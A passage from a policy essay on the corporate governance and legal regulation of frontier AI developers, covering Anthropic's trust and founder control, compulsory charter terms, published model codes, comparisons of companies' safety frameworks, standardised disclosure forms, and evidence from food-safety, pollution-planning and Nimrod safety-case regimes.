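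Anthropic called the trust an experiment and let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The company has not published the size of that majority. Fried and Reiter call the provision a "kill switch" and think it makes the structure workable, because trustees who fear removal will avoid extreme decisions. The provision also lets investors remove the trust in the kind of dispute for which Anthropic created it. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would do so when humanity was plainly in danger, if only because they would fear the public's reaction, but people rarely agree in advance that a danger is plain.

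The securities filing for Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing describes a structure that gives the founders much more formal power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a new entity controlled by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and public investors share the other 49.9 per cent. The trust can still elect most of the board, according to the filing, but it does not control the deciding seat alone. Boston 25 News reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

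Fried and Reiter found that before Anthropic's listing, the trust could appoint four of the seven directors, although some decisions needed a fifth vote or the agreement of a director chosen by investors. The founders can now block the trust's choice for the deciding seat. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that because the trust has power over the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that a nominating committee must be independent. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, on that committee.

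The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to work through the directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and Gadinis doubts that the trust could always remove a majority of them. If the old shareholder override survives and the founders' votes count towards it, outside investors could no longer abolish the trust without the founders' support.

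Anthropic's structure gives it more protection from investors than most listed companies have. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company warned buyers in its filing that this structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The structure makes it easier for the founders to keep that promise, but gives outsiders little recourse if they break it.

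Outsiders also had no part in writing Anthropic's purpose. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the company's corporate filings, found that its stated purpose in 2021 was AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later filings replaced this with the long-term benefit of humanity. The change may be harmless, but OpenAI would have had to give California 21 days' notice before making it.

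### Mandatory and optional terms

Corporate lawyers debated compulsory charter terms long before frontier AI developers existed. In *The Corporate Contract* (1989) and a later book, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel treated a company as a set of contracts. They argued that founders who offer investors bad terms get less for their shares, so they have a reason to offer good ones. They thought the law should supply standard terms, to save everyone from drafting their own, and let companies change them. On this view, a company may put a mission ahead of profit if it tells investors first, as Anthropic did.

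Lucian Bebchuk answered, also in 1989, that the argument works better for a new company's charter than for later amendments. Investors can refuse to buy shares at the start. Once they have bought, each owns too little for close study of a proposed change to be worthwhile, and managers can push through terms that investors would never have paid for. In *The Mandatory Structure of Corporate Law* (1989), Jeffrey Gordon similarly argued that some rules should be mandatory because insiders who have gained control can rewrite the terms in their own favour.

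All of these writers were mainly concerned with protecting shareholders. With severe AI risks, the shareholders may be the ones who want to remove a protection, and the losses would fall on people who own no shares. A share price reflects harm to strangers only if the company expects to pay for it. Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that effects on third parties can justify overriding a private bargain. But they thought society should deal with problems such as pollution by making them expensive, without interfering in how the company is run. A minimum standard for safeguards, backed by large fines, follows that advice more closely than a compulsory charter would.

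Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act (2018) would have legislated governance terms that large companies otherwise settle privately. Any company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed a federal charter that obliged its directors to consider everyone the company affected, including workers, customers and local communities. Employees would have elected at least 40 per cent of the board. Directors and executives would have had to wait several years before selling shares they received as pay, and the government could have revoked the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law. The Senate never voted on the bill.

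No comparable requirement has come into force for AI developers. The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not regulate a company's purpose or how its directors are appointed, and the federal proposals described above concentrate on safety plans, tests and audits. In 2025 a California legislator, Diane Papan, introduced a bill to stop nonprofit AI developers from converting to for-profit companies, but soon replaced its text with an unrelated measure. So far, the state has influenced a frontier developer's charter mainly through the negotiations with OpenAI.

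### The case for compulsory terms

Pressure from investors is the main reason to make charter terms compulsory. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and investors can ask for changes in return for their money, as SoftBank did. Employees paid in shares have similar interests. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. Some 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The directors had clear authority to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together afterwards.

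This episode is also awkward for Warren's approach. Letting staff elect two in five directors would have given more power to the people who had just defeated the safety-minded directors. Workers in an ordinary company bear many of the harms its management causes, but a developer's employees may gain a great deal from a risky release that mostly endangers others. If the aim is to protect outsiders, the seats would have to go to people with no stake in the company.

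A voluntary structure also puts the company that adopts it at a disadvantage. Fried and Reiter warn that if only one or two developers have independent guardians, rivals will take the opportunities those guardians refuse, and that regulators should not expect most companies to install guardians voluntarily. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, prominent researchers who left OpenAI to found their own companies, did not adopt such a structure. A law that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

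Outsiders have no vote, and Anthropic's argument about the public seems sound. But the company's answer depends on trustees who choose one another and on founders who can block the deciding seat. A legislature could at least require that someone who does not profit from a release has the power to stop it.

### The case against

Frontier developers have different structures. OpenAI answers to a foundation, and Anthropic to its founders and a trust. Google's AI laboratory is part of a group that also sells advertising and phones, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. A charter governs the whole company, so a rule that Google's directors must ignore profit on safety might extend to cars and phones unless legislators confined it to frontier models. They could do this by making Google move its laboratory into a separate company, but that would mean reorganising one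 of the largest businesses in the world to change who approves a model's release.

Boards can also comply in form only. A company could appoint loyal friends as its independent directors, give them little information and record a balanced discussion before every release. The public benefit form makes this easy. The attorneys general overseeing OpenAI anticipated part of the problem and gave the safety committee's chair access to all company board meetings and everything the board receives. But Fried and Reiter doubt that busy state officials will have the will or the means to police their agreement with OpenAI over time. Safety committees probably need an outside evaluator's report at least as much as formal powers.

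Some critics fear that guardians will do too much. Fried and Reiter base this concern on OpenAI's 2023 crisis and on Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel, the opposite of what the directors wanted. At OpenAI, similarly, Altman stayed while several researchers known for their concern about safety left.

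Two cases are a small sample, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if its directors had never acted, and a dispute over an ice cream business is weak evidence about a committee that can delay a model for a month. But the cases do suggest that a power to dismiss the chief executive is a poor safety tool, because using it puts the whole company at risk, whereas a power to hold back one release is much easier to use.

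Finally, a state that prescribes a charter may end up helping to run the company. California's agreement entitles the attorney general's office to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior staff, which is still supervision. But if officials chose the directors who decide on releases, a government could use those directors to favour a friendly developer or to obtain a model for its own purposes. The danger grows as models become more powerful, and a charter term is hard to reverse once a government has found it useful.

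These objections apply most strongly to a prescribed structure. A state could begin by making developers publish every document that determines who controls them. Charters are public in Delaware, but Fried and Reiter could not find out how many shareholders it takes to remove Anthropic's trustees, which decisions need extra votes on its board, or the full powers of OpenAI's safety committee. New York's registration form lists a developer's owners, but not who can overrule whom. If a legislature also wanted a minimum standard, it could require each developer to have a body that can stop a release. The body's members would have no financial stake, and executives could not dismiss them for using that power. Google could set up such a body inside its laboratory, and Anthropic could give the job to its trust.

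### Codes of conduct for models

Legislators could require a developer to publish its model's code of conduct, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, or they could decide its contents themselves. The arguments for requiring publication do not apply to state control of the contents.

Besides helping users tell a model's faults from its developer's choices, compulsory publication would make it harder for a developer to secretly train a model to favour its owner's business or politics, because employees would know that the published document was false and could report it. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about much else in AI policy, jointly proposed in 2024 that developers should disclose the principles they train their models to follow. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would have shielded developers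 from some lawsuits only if they published their models' specifications. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse, but they need not publish this information.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their codes, so a duty to publish would matter mainly for other companies and for models the published codes don't cover. When Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026, it said the document did not fully cover some models built for specialised uses. A government agency or a developer's own research staff may use such models, and without a duty to publish, outsiders have no way to learn what rules those models follow.

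A legal duty could make the codes worse, however. Much of Anthropic's constitution explains to the model the reasons for its guidance. If a false statement in the code could lead to a fine, lawyers might cut the explanations and add disclaimers, and the model would then be trained on the disclaimers. A developer could avoid this by publishing a separate summary, but readers would no longer see the text that shapes the model. Legislators could reduce the problem by punishing only deliberate deception, not every case where a model departs from its code.

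State control of the content also has supporters, because people who must live with these systems did not choose the values in them. Some rules of this kind already exist. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish its details. The rule addresses a specific danger, and a company can follow it without adopting the state's opinions.

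Governments sometimes regulate the values AI systems express as well as specific dangers. China's 2023 rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The American order is much milder than the Chinese rule because it applies to government purchases and lets suppliers show neutrality by disclosing their instructions and specifications. But officials still have to decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants government contracts has a reason to agree with them.

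If a government prescribed a model's opinions, the model would spread them to millions of users more efficiently than any newspaper, and those users might not notice. In the United States, such a law would also face the free-speech objections described earlier. Rules against particular acts, such as helping someone make a pathogen or hiding from users that they are talking to a machine, carry much less of this risk. Ordinary legislation can also set these rules and leave each developer to work out how to train its model to follow them.

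## Whether uniform documents tell outsiders more

Outsiders already compare developers' governance documents, but they have to put them into a common format themselves. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, puts the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI under shared headings, beside the matching measures in the EU's code of practice. This is tedious but feasible for five companies. A legal template is worth having only if it lets readers compare documents better than they can without it, and that depends largely on what companies would write in it.

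### What the frameworks have in common

In its latest count, from December 2025, METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve published frameworks. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. Only seven describe tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. The other five leave a large gap, because a weak test can keep a model's score below any threshold.

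These counts overstate how much the companies agree. METR credits both OpenAI and xAI with conditions for stopping a release, but the conditions differ. OpenAI holds back a model with a dangerous ability until the company judges its safeguards sufficient. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's framework rules out releasing a model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A model could easily meet one condition and fail the other.

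The lists of risks differ too. Eleven frameworks address biological or chemical weapons in some way, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list manipulation of people. Meta's covers cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons but sets no threshold for automated AI research. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code in its framework.

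Even on biological weapons, the companies measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the result depends on what rivals have already released. A model that is no better than a rival's existing one, but far more useful to a would-be attacker than anything from 2021, could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. A common form that fixed the baseline would remove this difference, which outsiders cannot do by reading the existing documents more carefully.

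### Grading the text

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, graded what the twelve frameworks promise. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governance, which includes who decides and who checks. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it, and SaferAI published over 100,000 words explaining the scores.

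Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best passage that any of the twelve had written on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Highest score | Score from copying the best passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
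| Safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent. Amazon did well on security, giving nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. The worst results were on subjects that matter a great deal to outsiders. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. None scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the median for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent.

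The results strengthen the case for a common form in governance, where good practice exists but most companies haven't written it down. Bank regulators and nuclear operators worked out long ago what a risk committee or an internal audit should look like, so companies could give meaningful answers about these in a template. Risk analysis is harder to standardise. No company states the probability of severe harm that it would accept, and even a document combining the best passages from all twelve would score only 39 per cent. Companies might leave a field for "acceptable probability of a catastrophe" blank, or enter a number just to fill it.

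SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they graded whether a promise exists and how firm it is, but not whether it is a good one. Alder, the imaginary developer that treats a model as dangerous once it breaches 60 of 100 test networks, would score well for its clear numerical threshold, even if 60 is far too high. A regulator who used such scores to decide which companies to examine could choose a more cautious rival with vaguer prose instead of Alder.

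The grades also depend on which documents the grader reads. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, because Meta describes its threat scenarios more explicitly and Google DeepMind hedges more. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considered evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI ranked G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, third with 24 per cent, and disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. A company some way behind the frontier may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, since it has few dangerous models to apply them to.

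Frameworks have grown longer since SaferAI graded them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The required topics seem to have made the documents longer and more complete without making them specific.

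### The bank privacy form

American banks offer a better test of a common form because for years they wrote privacy notices without one. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required financial institutions to tell customers how they share personal information, and at first each wrote its own notice. In 2001 the readability consultant Mark Hochhauser analysed 60 of these notices and found that a typical one required the reading skills of a third- or fourth-year college student.

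In 2009 eight federal agencies published a two-page model form. Institutions don't have to use it, but those that do get a safe harbour, meaning regulators treat them as having met the rules on what a notice must contain. Thousands adopted it. The main part is a table of seven reasons for sharing data, such as letting outside companies market to the customer. The agencies fixed the wording and order of the rows. For each reason, the bank states whether it shares data and whether the customer can limit the sharing.

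Because the form's wording was fixed, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University could write software that searched the web for its standard phrases, found the table in each notice and recorded the answers. Their first study, in 2013, covered more than 3,000 institutions. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices* (2016), by Cranor, Leon and Ur, extended the work to 6,191.

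The notices showed large differences in how much customer information institutions shared, even among institutions of the same type. Thousands shared some information without letting customers opt out, while others shared much less. Large institutions and those based in the north-east shared more than the rest. Customers could have found a more private bank by comparing notices, but few would have read enough of them to discover this.

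The program also found that some institutions wrongly told customers they could not limit a kind of sharing that the law entitles them to limit, and that others contradicted themselves. A notice is contradictory if, for example, its table reports sharing with affiliates but its second page says the bank has no affiliates. Regulators could have found these errors in the old notices only by reading each one closely.

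Much of this would help readers of AI governance documents. Fixed questions make a missing or contradictory answer easy to see, and the safe harbour shows how a government can get a form adopted without requiring it. Some questions about frontier developers also have yes-or-no answers, such as whether an outside evaluator tests every new model before release, whether the evaluator can publish its findings without the company's approval, whether safeguards apply to models that only staff use, and whether the chief executive can overrule the safety team. A journalist would learn more, and much faster, from a single page of such answers from each developer than from the twelve frameworks.

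Standardisation would save less labour here, because there are only about a dozen frameworks. SaferAI's researchers read all of them, just over 100 pages in total, without needing a program. Standardising system cards might help more, since they often run to more than a hundred pages and a leading company may publish several a year. A standard table at the front of each would let readers compare a company's models over time and against its rivals' models. But twelve companies are too few to reveal the kind of statistical patterns that Cranor and colleagues found among thousands of banks.

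The bigger difference is that some of a developer's answers depend on how things are measured. A bank can say whether it gives customer data to an outside marketer without measuring anything, but a developer's count of breached networks depends on the test used. Two companies could therefore complete the same row honestly and still mislead a reader who compared them. Pistillo's shared list of warning signs, with an agreed test for each, is an attempt to solve this problem. Without something like it, a template is more useful for facts about decisions and oversight than for test results.

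Cranor and colleagues also studied only what institutions stated. Their software could catch a bank that contradicted itself, but not one that falsely answered "No" throughout. It could not show anything the form left out, such as how long a bank keeps its customers' data.

### Boilerplate in annual reports

Listed companies in the United States have much more freedom in what they write about required topics. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has required most of them to describe their main risks in their annual reports. The SEC told them not to list risks that could apply to any company. Many did so anyway, partly because a 1995 law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts if they add meaningful warnings, so their lawyers have little reason to delete a warning that might later help in court.

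In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence examined annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Reports also came to contain more boilerplate (stock phrases that appear in many companies' reports), more sentences repeated from the year before, and less specific detail. Nearly all of the growth came from three subjects, including risk factors, and new disclosure requirements explained most of it.

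Researchers have found useful information in longer reports. Hope, Hu and Lu, in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), measured specificity by counting details such as names, places, dates and sums of money. Investors reacted more strongly to more specific risk-factor sections. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, in *Lazy Prices* (2020), compared each company's reports with its own earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording tended to have lower profits, lower share returns and more bankruptcies afterwards. Investors were slow to notice, apparently because few compared one year's text with the last.

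Repetition can make a change easier to detect if someone looks for it. SaferAI looked for changes in the frameworks of two AI developers. An early version of xAI's framework used "would" for several commitments, but the August 2025 version used "may". Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, then replaced this with an acceleration from "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its change. Readers had to compare whole documents to find these changes, which would have been obvious in a form with a fixed row for each threshold.

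The SEC tried a remedy of this kind in 2020, after its efforts to discourage generic risks had little success. It ordered companies to group their risks under relevant headings and to put any that could apply to every business at the end, under "General Risk Factors", where readers could skip them more easily. If the section exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

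AI regulators could borrow the idea by requiring a developer to separate its commitments from its background statements. The front of the document would contain only passages that name a measurable trigger and the action that follows it, and statements such as "Alder takes the risk of cyber-attacks seriously" would go at the back. Some frameworks would have very little at the front, which would show readers how few specific commitments the developer had made. Lawyers might respond by writing triggers so narrow that they would never apply, but a narrow trigger is easier to criticise than a vague one.

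### Two frameworks at one company

Since the Californian law took effect, the largest obstacle to comparison may be that companies write a separate document for the law alongside their own policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law required it, and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies kept their older policies.

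Biological weapons are a good test of the difference because all four documents address them. OpenAI copied the thresholds from its Preparedness Framework almost word for word into its legal framework and renamed them tiers, but it did not copy the consequences attached to them.

| What the model can do | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | "High": no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and security controls during development | "Tier 2": no safeguards specified for the tier |
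| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | "Critical": safeguards required during development as well | "Tier 3": no safeguards specified for the tier |

The legal framework has a general rule instead of safeguards for each tier. OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, which OpenAI itself determines. It may approve a model for continued development if the risk is acceptable, which implies that it might otherwise refuse, but the framework contains no explicit promise to stop development.

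The same gap exists for cyber-attacks, and it nearly mattered in August 2026. When OpenAI suspected that its Astra model might be Critical, its own policy required safeguards during development, and the company paused some training. The legal framework, which California enforces, describes much the same ability in its top cyber tier but doesn't require safeguards during development. If OpenAI had kept training, the state's Attorney General would probably have struggled to show a breach of that framework.

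The legal framework promises more elsewhere. It covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. It also commits OpenAI to considering every six months whether to update the model reports it files in Europe, recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and publishing its reasons for material changes. However, it sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release suits it better than testing beforehand. Because the EU's list of four risks is fixed, outsiders can see that these tiers are missing.

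The same document can also have different legal roles in different places. In California, the Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's whole legal framework. In Europe, it is the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the code of practice, and the AI Office receives that framework unredacted. European officials may therefore know more about OpenAI's safeguards than Californian ones do.

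Anthropic's two documents follow a similar pattern. When the legal framework appeared, Anthropic's own policy set two thresholds for biological and similar weapons. One concerned help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the other concerned help for state weapons programmes. Crossing either required Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards. The legal framework also sorts risks into tiers, but no binding safeguards attach to them, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies. Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" and concludes that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the framework is so easy to comply with.

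Anthropic gives a different account in its *Voluntary Commitments*, explaining that its own policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. This makes some sense, because the threat of penalties makes a company reluctant to put an experimental promise in a legal document, and it would be worse if the company stopped making such promises altogether. OpenAI likewise presents the legal framework as applying the relevant parts of its own approach to particular regulations, and expects readers to consult both.

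The voluntary half is not stable, however. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. GovAI on balance preferred honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. After the rewrite, the voluntary policy no longer promised so much more than the legal one. Anthropic then issued four more versions by July, so the policy changed five times in less than five months. A reader who wanted to know what Anthropic would do about a dangerous model had to follow both documents.

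Both companies therefore promise less in their legal texts than they did in their own policies at the time about what happens when a model becomes able to help with biological weapons. Neither company broke the law, because California requires a developer to describe its approach to safeguards but doesn't require a safeguard for each threshold. The Attorney General might still use the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk against a company that published a voluntary promise it never meant to keep, but that case would be harder to win than one over a plain breach of the legal framework.

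A common form could have made the omission easier to notice. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example that developers can adapt to the EU's code of practice, has a place for the safeguards required at each tier of risk. If California had prescribed a similar template, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have had to copy the safeguards from their own policies or leave the space empty. But no template can stop a developer from keeping a second document with better promises in it.

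### The OECD questionnaire and the EU's data summaries

Two standard forms for AI developers already exist, but neither has yet told outsiders much about severe risks. One is the OECD's questionnaire for companies that follow the voluntary code of conduct the G7 agreed in 2023 under the Hiroshima Process. Companies answer the same questions in seven areas, including risk evaluation, security, governance and the labelling of AI-generated content. In April 2025 the OECD published the first 20 responses, including those from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, several Japanese telecoms and technology companies, and a private school in South Korea.

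The OECD standardised the questions but left the answers as free text. A developer can therefore describe at length how it evaluates risk without giving a threshold or a test score. In its analysis of the responses, *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025), the OECD reported that developers use a mixture of methods, that larger technology companies tend to have more advanced practices, and that few companies have mature tools for marking AI-generated content. These findings are useful for understanding the industry, but they would not help anyone decide whether Google or OpenAI is more cautious about biological weapons.

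The questionnaire's main contribution may be that it reaches organisations without published safety frameworks. Most of its 20 respondents are not among the twelve companies that have one, and for some of them, their answers are the fullest public account of how they manage risk. However, the respondents include both a school and a frontier developer, which have little to compare. This suggests that a form for severe risks should go only to companies whose models pose them.

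The EU's template for training-data summaries has more fixed answers than the OECD's questionnaire, but there is little evidence from it so far. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Some of the earliest summaries came from developers who were already open about their data, such as Hugging Face and the Swiss universities behind the Apertus model. These summaries show that a willing developer can complete the form, but they give little indication of whether it can get information from a company that prefers secrecy.

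The template also shows that broad answer ranges limit what outsiders can learn. For text, a provider ticks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), from 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Two companies whose totals differ by a factor of nearly 10,000 could both tick the middle range, and the largest developers will probably all tick the top one. The Commission chose broad ranges partly to protect trade secrets. A form for severe risks would face the same pressure, and security would be a further reason to be vague. The list of web domains is more revealing, because a newspaper can check whether its own site is there, which the developer would probably not have told it.

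## Whether required documents change what developers do

Legislators passed these laws to prevent disasters, so better documents matter only if having to write them changes what companies do. The AI laws are too new to show whether it does. But governments have required safety plans from food processors, chemical plants, banks and armed forces for decades, and only some of those plans changed what people did.

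### Making a company plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by the stage at which the government intervenes. The government can order a meat plant to install a particular refrigerator, or it can limit the bacteria in the meat the plant sells. It can also make the plant work out where contamination might occur, write a plan to prevent it and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer call the last approach management-based regulation because the law requires the planning and the firm chooses the measures. California's SB 53 takes much the same approach.

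The approach suits problems where regulators can't easily measure the harm, and can't prescribe one technical fix because firms differ or the technology keeps changing. Severe AI risk meets both conditions. But the dozen or so frontier developers resemble one another far more than do the 15,000 or more chemical sites covered by the US Environmental Protection Agency's planning rules, so the argument for using the approach on AI depends mostly on how fast the technology changes.

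A planning rule can also discourage firms from looking for problems. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. The firm will then plan voluntarily if planning costs less than $100,000. Now add a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would make the firm carry out for $2 million. The expected cost of that is $200,000, so the firm does better by not looking. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that governments will usually have to enforce both planning and implementation, and that enforcing only the plans a firm chooses to write discourages it from finding problems.

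California law requires a large developer to address ten topics in a framework and then follow that framework, but the penalty for a violation is small compared with the cost of keeping an inconvenient commitment. Even the smallest company covered earns more in a day than the maximum penalty for one violation. If its framework required it to hold back an important model for a month, the company could save money by releasing the model anyway, even if it was sure the Attorney General would find out. Compliance would then depend mostly on fear of bad publicity or of lawsuits under other laws.

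Food safety gives some reason for optimism. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to identify hazards and plan controls for them. Inspectors were present at every plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet salmonella in the meat the department sampled fell by 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. The plans may not account for the whole drop, because the department set its own limits on bacteria at the same time and the before-and-after figures do not adjust for other changes in those years.

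### Pollution plans in fourteen states

Researchers have rarely tested planning laws against a proper comparison group. Coglianese and Nash (2006) found relatively few empirical studies of any kind. The best-known study is Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), which used the fact that 14 American states had adopted pollution-planning laws at different times.

Such a law can be undemanding. Massachusetts required plants that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how they used them, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. The plants did not have to carry out the plan, and the public could not read it.

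Bennear used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the chemicals that plants release, to compare changes at about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws. A recession or a cheaper solvent would affect both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the law. Plants under planning laws cut their reported releases by roughly 30 per cent more than the others, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, then faded.

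The fading makes sense if planning mainly uncovers savings a firm had overlooked. Wasted chemicals cost money, and the Massachusetts regulator described planning as a way to find reductions that made economic sense for a plant. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities there reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Once a plant has made the cheap changes, another plan gives it little reason to make expensive ones.

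There are several rival explanations for Bennear's result:

- **The states may differ in other ways.** A state whose voters want a planning law may also inspect plants more often. Coglianese and Lazer note that New England states without comparable laws also had better-than-average declines in emissions.
- **Congress passed its own Pollution Prevention Act in 1990.** *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of plants' releases, found that the federal act had a significant effect. A national law can't by itself explain a gap between states, but it came at about the same time as many of the state laws, which makes their effects harder to separate.
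- **The plants reported their own releases.** They could also stop reporting a chemical once they used less than a set amount. In a later paper, *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that this could account for as much as 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

Even so, a fairly weak law probably did reduce pollution for a while. AI developers have similar incentives for some safeguards. Better security for model weights protects a company's most valuable asset as well as the public, so a duty to plan for theft may well lead to improvements. A promise to delay a profitable release has no such private benefit, and the pollution study gives little reason to expect a planning law to make companies keep it.

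### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when leaked fuel reached a very hot air pipe. The Ministry of Defence had already commissioned and accepted a safety case arguing that the Nimrod was acceptably safe to fly.

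*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the crash. Instead, preparing the safety case had become a "tickbox" exercise. Everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and looked for documents to confirm it. Fuel leaks were familiar in the fleet, and in 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod.

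BAE Systems, the manufacturer that wrote most of the safety case, left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The fire hazard in the compartment was one of those it left unresolved. The ministry's project team then dealt with the remaining hazards on an inadequate basis. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, signed off the work without properly reading BAE's reports. None of the three organisations' checks exposed the failure, which came to light only after the crash, when investigators compared the paperwork with the aircraft.

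Haddon-Cave recommended making named senior officers personally accountable for safety and creating an independent regulator for military airworthiness, which the government set up in 2010. He also wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases", written largely by the people who knew the aircraft and easy for them to understand. The new name was meant to make authors look for dangers instead of reassurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them.

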